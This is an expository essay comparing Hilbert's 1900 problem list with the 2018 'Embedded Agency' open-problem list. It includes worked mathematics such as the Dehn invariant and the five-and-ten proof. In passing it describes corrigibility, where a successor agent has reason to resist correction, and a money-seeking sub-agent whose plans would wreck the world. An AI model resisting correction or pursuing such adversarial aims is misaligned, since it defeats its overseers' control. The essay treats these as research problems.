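# Hilbert's 1900 problem list and the embedded agency list: what makes a list of open problems organise a field

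## The two lists and how they came to be written

Hilbert's problems are 23 questions that the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900 as work for the coming century. They cover most of the mathematics of the day, from infinite sets to the calculus of variations. The embedded agency list comes from "Embedded Agency", a series of illustrated blog posts published in 2018 by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It has four subproblems and ten named open problems, all about agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Most theories of rational choice treat an agent as if it stood outside the world it acts on, whereas this list sets out open questions about agents that are part of that world. The series became a reference point for theoretical work on AI alignment, the effort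 to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them.

### Hilbert's lecture

In the winter of 1899–1900, the organisers of the second International Congress of Mathematicians, to be held in Paris in August 1900, invited Hilbert to give one of the main addresses. He taught at Göttingen, which *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes as the world's leading mathematics department at the time. According to Thiele's *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*, he wavered between replying to Henri Poincaré, who had spoken at the previous congress on pure analysis and mathematical physics, and presenting a collection of open questions. Hilbert's friend Hermann Minkowski wrote on 5 January 1900 in favour of the questions. Minkowski thought it would be most tempting to look into the future and list the problems that mathematicians should attempt in the new century.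 With such a list, he wrote, Hilbert could have "people talking about your lecture decades later".

Hilbert was still undecided at the end of March, when he asked another friend, Adolf Hurwitz, for his opinion. He was lecturing ten hours a week that summer and missed the congress's deadline, so the programme sent to members listed no talk by him. In mid-July both friends received the page proofs of a long paper, "Mathematische Probleme", and advised him to shorten it for the lecture.

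Hilbert gave the best-known talk in the history of the congress in a side session. On the morning of 8 August 1900, at the Sorbonne, he opened a joint sitting of the section on bibliography and history and the section on teaching. *Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert, 1900), the published text, gives his reason for choosing the subject, which is that anyone who wants an idea of where mathematics is going should look over the questions it has not yet settled. He offers his own selection "tentatively as it were". He also says he is convinced, though he admits nobody has proved it, that every definite mathematical problem can be settled exactly, either by an answer or by a proof that the solution sought cannot exist.

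Hilbert had time for ten problems. Charlotte Angas Scott (1900) described the congress for American readers in *The International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris*. About 1,000 mathematicians had said they would come, some 250 did, and the sectional meetings averaged about 90. Scott called the discussion after Hilbert's talk "rather desultory". One speaker, identified in the congress record as Rudolf Mehmke (reproduced in English in MacTutor's *1900 ICM*), claimed that a German writer had got further with the general equation of the seventh degree than Hilbert allowed. Scott saw no adequate grounds for this. Giuseppe Peano objected more precisely that Italian colleagues had already produced the axioms for arithmetic that Hilbert was asking for. But Thiele notes that by September the American mathematician George Bruce Halsted was calling Hilbert's paper "epoch-making".

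No manuscript of the speech survives, and the sources disagree about which ten problems Hilbert read out. The table in Grattan-Guinness's *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* includes the 12th problem but not the 7th. Scott, who attended the congress and is probably the better witness, reports that Hilbert read the 7th. That problem asks for a proof that certain powers are transcendental, meaning that they are not roots of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

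### The 23 printed problems

All 23 problems appeared that autumn in the journal of the Göttingen Academy of Sciences. A second German printing followed in 1901, in the *Archiv der Mathematik und Physik*, with three added paragraphs. One, in the 13th problem, addressed Mehmke's remark; another, in the 14th, cited a recent result by Hurwitz that Hilbert had omitted; the third went into the 23rd. Léonce Laugel translated this version into French for the congress proceedings of 1902, where the organisers placed it among the plenary lectures because they now thought it so important. Mary Winston Newson's English translation appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* the same year. The reviewer for the main German abstracting journal copied out the titles but skipped three, so its readers learnt of only twenty problems, as Grattan-Guinness points out.

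The number 23 is partly an accident of editing. In Hilbert's notebooks, Thiele found a 24th problem that Hilbert had meant for the Paris lecture and then dropped. The problem was to find criteria for the simplicity of proofs and a way to show that a given proof is the simplest possible. Hilbert also left out two of the most famous questions of the time, Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem in mechanics, though he used both in the preamble as examples of what a good problem can do for a science.

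The historian Jeremy Gray sorts the problems into four groups. The first six concern foundations. The 1st problem, Cantor's continuum problem, is stated precisely. Two infinite collections are equal in size if their members can be paired one to one. The whole numbers and the real numbers (all the points on a line) cannot be paired this way, and Hilbert wanted a proof that no infinite collection of real numbers has a size in between. This group also includes the call for axioms of arithmetic and a much looser one for axioms of physics. The next six problems draw on number theory. They include questions about the distribution of prime numbers and the 10th problem, which calls for a finite procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Gray calls the six after that a mixed bag of algebra and geometry. They include the question of how identical solids can fill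 space. The last five belong to analysis, toward which Hilbert's own interests were moving.

### Alexei and Emmy

The embedded agency list needs more introduction, because its problems make little sense until the reader knows what Demski and Garrabrant are dissatisfied with. *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of their series, begins with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any sequence of button presses. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is outside the game, nothing in it can change him, and he can treat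 himself as a single indivisible thing.

Alexei is a dualistic agent, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it through fixed input and output channels. His mathematical counterpart is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. At each step, the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler worlds count for more. For each possible action, AIXI calculates the expected total reward up to some final step, averaging over these programs and assuming that it will keep choosing well. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in any computable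 environment.

But no computer could run AIXI. The worlds it considers are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of those worlds can contain AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant say that the agent is made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. They use AIXI partly as a contrast to embedded agents and partly as a standard to aim for. It makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they would like to understand Emmy equally well.

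Emmy is playing real life. She is an embedded agent, and she differs from Alexei in four ways.

Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. Alexei can compare what the game would do for each button he might press, but Emmy's choice is a fact about the world that contains her, and she will make only one choice, so it is not obvious what "the best of her options" means.

Emmy is also smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. In Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning from evidence, an agent starts with a large set of possible worlds and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot do this because her head is too small to hold even one correct candidate.

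The agent can also reason about and improve herself, which raises the question of how she can be sure that the changes are improvements and that she will keep her original goals.

Finally, she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and some of her parts might start working towards goals that are not hers.

These complications overlap. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, in which case she also lacks a clean boundary with fixed channels.

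### Four subproblems and ten open problems

Demski and Garrabrant drew a subproblem from each of the four differences, though they insist that the four subproblems are aspects of a single topic. They list what they regard as the main open problems under each subproblem, giving each problem about a line.

In the embedded agency list, decision theory is about how an embedded agent can optimise at all. The first open problem, logical counterfactuals, is how to reason about what would happen if you took one action when you can prove that you will take another. The difficulty is plainest for a computer program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, since supposing that it does something else leads to a contradiction. The second problem concerns environments that contain copies of the agent or trustworthy predictions of what it will do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine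 Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), an earlier MIRI research agenda, gives a good example, in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Neither player can influence the other, but they are bound to make the same move. An agent that uses standard causal reasoning holds its opponent's move fixed while it varies its own, so it betrays even if it knows that the opponent is a copy. The third problem, logical updatelessness, is how to extend updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw any evidence, to agents that are unsure of logical facts.

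Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. The first open problem here is logical uncertainty, the question of how to combine logic with probability. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a ball that drops into a complicated machine and comes out of one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute to expect, but probability theory assumes that anyone who knows how the machine is built also knows where the ball will come out. Multi-level modelling is the problem of keeping several models of the same world at different levels of description and moving between them. The problem of ontological crises is what an agent should do when it finds that its model, or even its goal, rests on concepts that do not match reality. For example, if its goal is defined in terms of atoms, it is unclear how the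 agent should look for atoms once its best model of the world is quantum.

Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. Vingean reflection is the problem of how to reason about, and trust, agents much smarter than yourself. If you could work out everything such an agent would do, it would not be smarter than you, so trust has to rest on something more general. Löb's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem make this difficult because they limit how far a formal system can prove the soundness of another system that reasons as it does. Value learning is the problem of how the successor can learn the original agent's goals when that agent is inconsistent and less intelligent than the successor. Corrigibility is the problem of getting the successor to allow corrections, or even help with them, when most goals give it a reason to resist.

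The single open problem in subsystem alignment is how to search for good solutions without producing optimisers that work against the agent running the search. Suppose an agent wants to save the world, needs money to do it, and sets up a sub-agent that cares only about money. The sub-agent may propose plans that look merely profitable but would wreck the world. The same thing can happen by accident, since any search through a rich enough space of programs may turn up one with aims of its own.

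### Where the embedded agency list came from

Hilbert drew his problems from all over mathematics, while Demski and Garrabrant drew mostly on one earlier document from their own institute, the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. In the paper that grew out of the blog posts, they call their research directions largely a refactoring, or reorganisation, of that agenda. The agenda covers six research topics and contains fourteen items labelled "Technical problem" and one labelled "Philosophical problem". Seven of the ten open problems of 2018 have a clear counterpart in it.

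| Subproblem | Open problem in "Embedded Agency" | Nearest item in Soares and Fallenstein |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals | Logical counterfactuals |
| | Copies and predictions of the agent | No labelled problem; the game against a copy is an example |
| | Logical updatelessness | No labelled problem; updateless decision theory is a promising lead |
| Embedded world-models | Logical uncertainty | Logical uncertainty, a whole topic |
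| | Multi-level modelling | Multi-level world-models |
| | Ontological crises | Ontology identification |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection |
| | Value learning | Value specification, a whole topic |
| | Corrigibility | Corrigibility |
| Subsystem alignment | Avoiding adversarial optimisers | None |

The framing changed more than the contents did. Soares and Fallenstein had practical reasons for picking their topics. They wanted problems that people could make progress on at once, that few others were studying, that would help specifically with making systems safe, and that nobody could safely leave to the AI systems themselves. They ended with a "call to arms". Demski and Garrabrant present much the same material as one central mystery about how the world works, with several smaller mysteries as ways into it.

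MIRI's afterword, *Embedded Curiosities*, explains that the series has treated its research directions as an "intellectual puzzle" and not as an "instrumental strategy". It says that concern about AI risk still motivates most researchers in the area, but that talk of strategy tempts readers to link each problem directly to a particular way an AI system could fail. In most cases no such link is intended. Nobody imagines, for example, that future AI systems will be written in second-order logic. The concern is that the basic concepts people now use to think about agency are wrong, as shown by how badly they apply to an agent like Emmy, and that developers who still rely on them when building powerful systems will be in a bad position. The later paper compares the difference between this work and more applied alignment research to the difference between science and engineering.

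MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a "major update" to the 2018 text, with new discussions of several topics, including Newcomblike problems (decisions in which someone has already predicted what you will choose), Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop tracking what you care about once you optimise for it) and the prediction of rare catastrophes. The revised text illustrates the last of these with a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a disaster. If you cannot read the code and can only watch the output, the number of 1s you would have to see before you could be certain of the program grows, with the program's length, faster than any computable function. The update kept the four subproblems, and most of the additions explain at greater length what the first version had only sketched.

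Admirers of Hilbert's list credit it with four things that a comparison has to treat separately: exact questions, recognised solutions, prestige and agenda-setting. A question is exact if its terms are defined well enough that experts agree on what would answer it. When a list starts from informal notions, somebody has to supply those definitions first. A solution is recognised if the relevant community accepts that it settles the question. Grattan-Guinness remarks that even a partial solution to one of Hilbert's problems has brought great prestige to whoever found it. Agenda-setting, the hardest of the four to establish, means causing people to work on something they would otherwise have left alone or reached only later. Thiele writes that many mathematicians followed each contribution to the problems closely and directed their own research accordingly, but showing that the list set the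 agenda also requires some idea of what they would have done without it.

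## Exact questions and research programmes

Fewer than half of the items on Hilbert's list are clear questions, despite the list's reputation for them. An item on a list of open problems can be an exact question, such as Hilbert's 7th problem, on transcendental powers. It can also be a question that looks exact but has several readings, so that two people who answer it may find they have answered different questions. Or it can be a research programme, a call to develop a theory or method that no single result would complete.

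Hilbert's 5th problem has several readings. The mathematician Sophus Lie had built a theory of continuous groups of transformations, such as the rotations of a sphere. He assumed that the functions describing them are differentiable, so that calculus applies to them, and Hilbert asked how much of the theory holds without that assumption. According to the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin showed in the early 1950s that the assumption is unnecessary, but a more general interpretation of the problem is still open. Grattan-Guinness finds two problems in Hilbert's text, a specific one about Lie's groups and a broader one about weakening differentiability, and suspects that later writers have not distinguished them.

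### How clearly Hilbert stated his problems

In the preamble to his list, Hilbert cites an old French mathematician who thought a theory incomplete until you could explain it to the first man you met in the street. Hilbert demands this clarity even more of a problem. He says a problem should be hard but not out of reach, and its solution should follow in a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses. He adds that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain.

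By these standards his own list is uneven. Judged by Hilbert's wording, nine of the 23 problems have an exact question at their centre: the 1st, 3rd, 7th, 8th, 10th, 14th, 17th, 18th and 19th. Eight look definite but have several readings (the 2nd, 5th, 9th, 12th, 13th, 20th, 21st and 22nd). The other six are closer to programmes. No source sorts them in quite this way, and another reader might move several. In the 16th, for instance, Hilbert calls for a "thorough investigation" of how the separate branches of certain curves can lie, which is a programme, but he also asks for the maximum number of a certain kind of closed cycle, which is an exact question. In the 20th, he asks whether every problem of a certain class has a solution, provided that the notion of a solution is suitably extended "if need be", so the solver must decide whether and how to extend it.

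Grattan-Guinness thinks that Hilbert never considered carefully what a problem is, and so mixed problems proper with research programmes, foundational studies and requests for algorithms. His main example is the 23rd, the "further development of the methods of the calculus of variations", since Hilbert could have urged the same for every branch of mathematics. He also doubts that the 2nd, the 6th (on the axioms of physics) and the 15th are problems proper. When he counts the real problems in each item, his entry for both the 2nd and the 15th is "0?1?".

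Hilbert's 2nd problem asked for a proof that no finite chain of reasoning from his published axioms for arithmetic could reach a contradiction. That goal is definite, but Hilbert was less definite about the means, since he asked for a "direct" proof without saying what it could assume. The gap began to matter in 1931, when Kurt Gödel showed that a standard system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians still debate whether Gödel's result settles Hilbert's question, so the problem seems best described as a question with several readings.

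Grattan-Guinness has a stronger case against the 15th problem. Hermann Schubert had used a principle that nobody had justified to count the geometrical figures that satisfy given conditions. For example, two straight lines meet all four of a set of given lines in general position. Hilbert wanted a rigorous basis for Schubert's numbers and an exact account of when they hold. One can imagine finishing this task, but the Simons Foundation reports no consensus on whether Haibao Duan and Xuezhi Zhao did so in 2020.

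Introducing the 23rd problem, Hilbert writes that he has so far chosen problems "as definite and special as possible", because these attract us most and often have the most lasting influence. He wants to close with a general one because he thinks the calculus of variations deserves more appreciation than it gets. This branch of mathematics looks for the curve or surface that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible, such as the curve down which a marble rolls fastest. Hilbert attributes its neglect partly to a lack of good textbooks, then spends several pages on a method of his own. To test whether a curve gives a minimum, mathematicians usually varied it slightly and calculated the first-order effect on the quantity, then the second-order effect, which took much more work. Hilbert instead assigns a slope to every point of the plane, choosing the slopes so that a related integral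 has the same value along every path between two given points. Comparing this integral with the original one tests for a minimum without the second calculation. The 23rd problem promotes a branch of mathematics and demonstrates a method for it, and no theorem could complete it, although by Hilbert's own account the branch began with a definite problem, the one about the marble.

Gray is more forgiving of the loose questions. He told the Simons Foundation that if he were Hilbert's lawyer, he would call them "vague for a purpose". On this view, loose wording leaves mathematicians free to find the version worth answering, a freedom that the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems of 2000 cannot allow. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* first compares the list to a term paper thrown together at the last minute, but later reaches a similar opinion.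 It argues that nobody knows in advance whether an unsolved problem is the right question, and that sometimes the most important effect of Hilbert's problems was that mathematicians worked out what the right questions were.

Gray's defence suits the 23rd problem, where Hilbert says that he is being general and gives his reason. It works less well where Hilbert thought he was being definite, as in the 13th. There he asked for a proof that a certain equation of the seventh degree has no solution in terms of continuous functions of two variables. Vladimir Arnold and Andrey Kolmogorov settled this in 1957. But some mathematicians now suspect, partly because of hints in Arnold's work, that Hilbert meant to ask something more general. If they are right, he wrote down the wrong question, and it is hard to see what purpose that served.

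### Cutting up a tetrahedron

The 3rd problem is an example of an exact question. If two polygons have the same area, you can always cut one into finitely many pieces with straight cuts and reassemble them into the other. Solids are harder. Euclid proved that two tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular bases) have the same volume if their bases and heights are equal, but his proof had to approximate them endlessly with smaller and smaller pieces. Carl Friedrich Gauss complained about this in letters to Christian Ludwig Gerling. Hilbert suspected that the result could not be proved by cutting and reassembling, and he asked for a proof that it couldn't.

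Hilbert also said that, to solve the problem, it would be enough to find two tetrahedra with equal bases and equal heights that cannot be cut into matching pieces, even after gluing identical tetrahedra onto both. This is a success criterion, meaning a condition stated in advance that a proposed solution must meet.

Hilbert's student Max Dehn solved the third problem in 1900, before the lecture was in print. He found a quantity, now called the Dehn invariant, that does not change when a solid is cut up and reassembled, and showed that it differs between some solids of equal volume.

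To calculate it, take each edge of the solid and measure its length ℓ and its dihedral angle θ, which is the angle inside the solid between the two faces that meet there. Then choose a function f that turns angles into numbers and obeys two rules:

- f(α + β) = f(α) + f(β)
- f(π) = 0, where π is 180 degrees in radians

The rules force f to be zero for every rational multiple of π. For example, f(π/2) has to be zero because twice f(π/2) is f(π). The invariant D is the sum of ℓ × f(θ) over all the edges. (The modern definition combines all possible choices of f into one object, but a single well-chosen f will do here.)

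Where a plane cuts across an edge of the solid, it divides the length into two parts with the same angle, and their contributions add up to the old one. Where it runs along an edge, it divides the angle, and by the first rule the two new values add up to the old one. Where it crosses a face, each piece gains a new edge of the same length, and the two angles there add up to π, so by the second rule their contributions cancel. Further cuts may meet inside the solid, but the angles around an edge there add up to 2π, so those contributions cancel too. The pieces therefore have the same total as the original solid, and so does any solid reassembled from them.

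A cube with side a has 12 edges, all with dihedral angle π/2. Since f(π/2) = 0, its invariant is 12 × a × 0 = 0.

A regular tetrahedron with side b has 6 edges. Their dihedral angle θ is about 70.5 degrees, and its cosine is exactly 1/3. The invariant is 6 × b × f(θ), which would have to be zero if θ were a rational multiple of π. But it is not. If it were, the angles θ, 2θ, 3θ and so on would keep returning to the same few positions on a circle, and their cosines would take only finitely many values. In fact the cosines are 1/3, −7/9, −23/27, 17/81 and so on. Each comes from the two before it by the rule

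cos((n+1)θ) = (2/3) cos(nθ) − cos((n−1)θ),

and the numerator is never divisible by 3, so the denominators grow for ever. The two rules therefore leave f(θ) free. Set it to 1, and the tetrahedron's invariant is 6b, which is not zero. No finite number of cuts can turn a regular tetrahedron into a cube.

Hilbert asked about two tetrahedra, so the proof needs one more step. A triangular prism has invariant zero, like the cube, because its three parallel side edges have equal lengths and angles that add up to π, and the angles at each matching pair of top and bottom edges also add up to π. Euclid knew how to cut a triangular prism into three tetrahedra, each with the same base and height as the next. Some prism can be cut this way so that one of the three is regular. If Hilbert's suspicion were wrong, all three would have the same invariant, and since the invariants add up to zero, each would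 be zero. But the regular tetrahedron's invariant is not zero, so at least one neighbouring pair cannot be cut into matching pieces. Gluing identical tetrahedra onto both members of the pair doesn't change this, since it adds the same amount to both invariants.

Anyone who accepts the definitions has to accept the answer. The same question had come up in a mathematics contest in Kraków in 1882, and Ludwik Birkenmajer had solved it by a different method but not published his solution. Scientific American treats the earlier solution as a sign that the problem was too easy. It is also good evidence that the problem was exact, because two people with no contact solved recognisably the same problem.

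The 4th problem, "Problem of the straight line as the shortest distance between two points", comes from the same part of geometry but is very different. Mathematicians had already obtained new geometries by giving up one of Euclid's axioms, and Hilbert asks whether other geometries have an "equal right" to stand next to Euclid's. He then narrows this to a geometry that keeps the ordinary axioms except the one about congruent triangles, and assumes instead that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. But he immediately says that Minkowski had constructed one, by measuring distance so that the points at a fixed distance from a centre can form a convex surface other than a sphere. Hilbert had found a related geometry himself.

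The remaining task is the "construction and systematic treatment" of all such geometries, and Hilbert doesn't say how systematic the treatment has to be. The Simons Foundation lists the problem as "Too vague" but adds that the question has inspired research.

### Sorting the embedded agency problems

In *Embedded Agency*, the paper version of their series, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call their work an informal survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning. LessWrong's *Embedded Agency*, a topic page on a forum where much theoretical alignment work appears, describes the subject as "not a fully formalized research agenda". Neither source promises exact questions, but the table still sorts the ten problems, for reasons that draw on the paper. The verdicts are not Demski and Garrabrant's.

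| Open problem | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logical counterfactuals | Several readings | There is an exact example of failure, but no agreed meaning of reasoning well about an action you will not take |
| Copies and predictions of the agent | Several readings | The games are exact, but people dispute which move is right and whether an agent controls its copy's move |
| Logical updatelessness | Research programme | It asks for a combination of two theories, one of them unfinished, without saying what the combination must achieve |
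| Logical uncertainty | Several readings | Each standard for good beliefs about unproved statements gives a different question |
| Multi-level modelling | Research programme | Models should "transition nicely", but nothing says what makes a transition nice |
| Ontological crises | Research programme | It asks what an agent should do, with no standard for a right response |
| Vingean reflection | Several readings | The criterion is trust without exact prediction, but how wide a range of agents a solution must cover is open |
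| Value learning | Research programme | If the original agent's wishes are inconsistent, nothing fixes which goals its successor should learn |
| Corrigibility | Several readings | The statement contains two demands, that the successor allow corrections or that it help with them |
| Avoiding adversarial optimisers | Research programme | It covers every kind of search, and the paper itself calls "optimization" and "search" ambiguous |

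None of the ten problems on the embedded agency list is an exact question. Gray's defence of Hilbert's vague problems might fit this list better than it fits Hilbert's, because if people have the wrong concepts, a precise question that uses them could be about the wrong thing. But unlike the embedded agency list, Hilbert's also included exact problems, so a reader who could do nothing with the vague 4th could work on the 3rd instead.

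### The five-and-ten problem

The embedded agency list comes closest to exactness in an example that Demski and Garrabrant use to explain logical counterfactuals. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent A and its world U are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code. A outputs the amount it takes, 5 or 10, and U outputs the same number as the payoff.

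The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the five dollars if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five dollars, even though five is less than ten and you would expect no proof to the contrary.

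The culprit is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because you might expect a sensible system to trust its own proofs whatever P is.

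Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". The second half is absurd as a description of this world. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds the proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the five dollars.
3. The world then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
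4. The agent does not output 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it, so the second half of P is true too.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

All of this follows from the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes the five dollars.

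Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent turns down the ten dollars because it has proved that taking them would gain it nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns them down. The reasoning sounds circular but is valid. More thinking does not help, because the agent goes wrong precisely when it searches for long enough.

Each of several natural repairs has its own counterexample. One repair is to have the agent look for any proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and take whichever action comes out better. The agent then takes the ten in this simple world. But spurious proofs can also be short, and in a world that is harder to predict, a spurious proof may be the shortest.

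Adding uncertainty also often fails. An agent might nearly always take the left-hand path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Because a damaged agent would probably do other harmful things too, the agent expects going right to be a disaster, and it goes left for that reason alone.

One could instead force the agent to try every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and let it learn from the results. It would then learn what happens when it acts out of character, which can differ from what happens when it acts that way as a rule. For example, a security guard who steals once on a random impulse might get away with it because no employer could have predicted it, but an employer who judges character well would never hire a guard who was generally willing to steal.

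So the failure is exact, and anyone can check it on paper, just as they can check Dehn's argument. Hilbert's 3rd problem concerned a claim about all pairs of tetrahedra with equal bases and heights, so one counterexample was enough to settle it. The five-and-ten argument refutes only one design for an agent. It leaves open how to design a better one and what "better" would mean. Taking the ten dollars can't be the criterion, because a program that only prints 10 would pass. A criterion would have to specify the right choice in each of a whole range of worlds, and that requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, which was the original question.

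Demski and Garrabrant recognise this difficulty. They point out that correct reasoning about the two bills seems easy to write down from the outside. You put one agent into the problem, see what it earns, and then try another. But to do so you must already have separated the agent from the rest of the world so that another agent can take its place, which they say is most of the work. The agent can't do this from the inside. They consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents invent them. In their view, even this would leave something to explain, because people do make decisions somehow and have no trouble taking the ten dollars.

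LessWrong's topic page lists a December 2021 post titled "A Possible Resolution To Spurious Counterfactuals". The embedded agency list gives no standard for deciding whether that proposal, or any other, succeeds.

Multi-level modelling lacks even an exact example of failure. In Demski and Garrabrant's account, limited computing power makes the agent rely mostly on rough models of things like tables and chairs, and it must decide when to switch to a finer model. It must also translate between the levels, because they don't match perfectly. When they contradict each other, the conflict may be harmless, since the rough model is only approximate, or it may mean that one of the models is badly wrong. This is plausible, but there is no program to run or proof to check. A researcher who wanted to start here would first have to invent an example in which an agent handles its levels badly, and then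 persuade others that it was a good example.

### Taking the problems one at a time

Most of Hilbert's problems can be solved separately. Dehn didn't have to wait for progress on the other 22. Nor did Emil Artin, who solved the 17th in 1927, or Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider, who independently solved the 7th in 1934. Hilbert did link some of the problems. He described a general reciprocity law, the subject of the 9th problem, as the most important key to part of the 12th, and he introduced the 20th as closely connected with the 19th. But even these have their own statements, so people can work on one without the other. Hilbert still ended by calling mathematics an indivisible whole, and he expected unsuspected connections between its branches to appear as its theories developed.

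Demski and Garrabrant say at the start that the four differences between Emmy and Alexei are not "a partition" and are "very entangled with each other". Their later discussion supports this. Updateless decision theory works only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possibility. An agent smaller than the world cannot do that, so a problem in decision theory becomes one about world-models. Robust delegation leads back to decision theory. Someone who notices that umbrellas go with rain and carries one to make it rain has chosen a bad proxy for a goal, and avoiding such mistakes requires getting counterfactuals right.

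Even the number of problems is unsettled. The paper's introduction names ten, but each of the four main sections opens with its own list, and these lists have 24 entries in total, some of them overlapping. For example, the introduction's one problem about adversarial optimisers becomes four in the section lists.

This presumably makes it harder for a newcomer to find a piece to work on, though nobody appears to have measured the effect. A mathematician in 1900 could read one page of Hilbert's paper and begin. Someone who chooses logical updatelessness has to learn about logical uncertainty first, and the theory of logical uncertainty is itself unfinished. Progress on one problem may also depend on assumptions that another problem removes. Forced exploration, for example, teaches an agent realistic counterfactuals only if the true world is among those it considers possible, and an embedded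 agent cannot count on that. It is also hard for a student to plan a thesis around a question when neither the student nor the supervisor can say what would count as answering it.

Some pieces can be separated out, but they are smaller than the ten named problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe one, the grain of truth problem, that already has a very general solution. Several agents learn about one another while playing a game, and the task is to find starting beliefs that give some probability to what the other players will actually do. If each agent tries to predict the others by running their programs, and those programs do the same, the calculation never ends. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and that answer at random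 where a definite answer would produce a paradox. The agents can then reason about each other as ordinary parts of the world. But they need unlimited computing power, so the solution does not cover an agent like Emmy, who is smaller than her world.

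## How an informal question becomes an exact one

Since none of the ten problems on the embedded agency list is exact, it is tempting to conclude that the list cannot organise research at all. The argument would go like this:

1. A field makes progress only if its members agree on the questions.
2. People can agree on a question only if its central terms have formal definitions.
3. The central terms of the embedded agency list have no formal definitions.
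4. So the embedded agency list cannot organise a field.

Hilbert's list is a good test of the first two premises because some of its informal problems later became exact. The third premise was already partly false when Demski and Garrabrant published their list in 2018.

Formalisation means replacing an informal notion with a mathematical definition, so that people can prove or refute claims about it. Before looking for theorems, people often need to replace muddled concepts with usable ones, which MIRI researchers call deconfusion. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated this in 2018 with infinity. The question of how eight plus infinity can still be infinity confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but it no longer confuses students because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Hilbert's 1st problem depended on that work, since nobody could have asked it before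 Cantor defined what it means for two infinite collections to be equal in size.

### A "process" that nobody had defined

In his 10th problem, Hilbert asked for a "process" that can determine, in a finite number of operations, whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, 3x + 6y = 1 has no solution, because the left side is always a multiple of 3, while x² − 2y² = 1 has infinitely many, including x = 3, y = 2. Mathematicians had been settling such equations since antiquity, but each kind needed its own trick, and Hilbert wanted one method for all of them.

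Hilbert didn't define "process", and nobody in 1900 could have. Yuri Matiyasevich, in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, calls the wording "rather vague" and adds that the word "algorithm" would hardly have helped, since mathematicians knew many particular algorithms but had no general definition of one. The lack of a definition didn't matter as long as people expected the answer to be yes. If somebody had produced a method, others could have seen that it worked, as they can with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

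A negative answer is much harder to state, because a proof that no process exists must cover every possible process, including those nobody has thought of. Earlier impossibility proofs avoided this difficulty because the question itself limited the tools. The problem of squaring the circle, for instance, allowed only ruler and compass, whereas the 10th problem set no such limit.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently supplied the missing definition in 1936. Church used the lambda calculus, his notation for functions. Turing started from a clerk calculating with pencil and paper and reduced the work to an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. He showed that his machines can calculate exactly the functions that Church's notation can express. Nobody can prove that these are all the functions a person could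 calculate by following rules, because that notion is informal. Logicians accept the claim, known as Church's thesis, because other attempts at a definition have led to the same functions and nobody has found a method that calculates any others.

Church and Turing were working on a later question of Hilbert's about a method for deciding which formulas of logic are valid. Matiyasevich says he cannot trace any direct influence of the 10th problem on the 1930s definitions of an algorithm. The 10th problem became exact because logicians needed the same concept for a different question.

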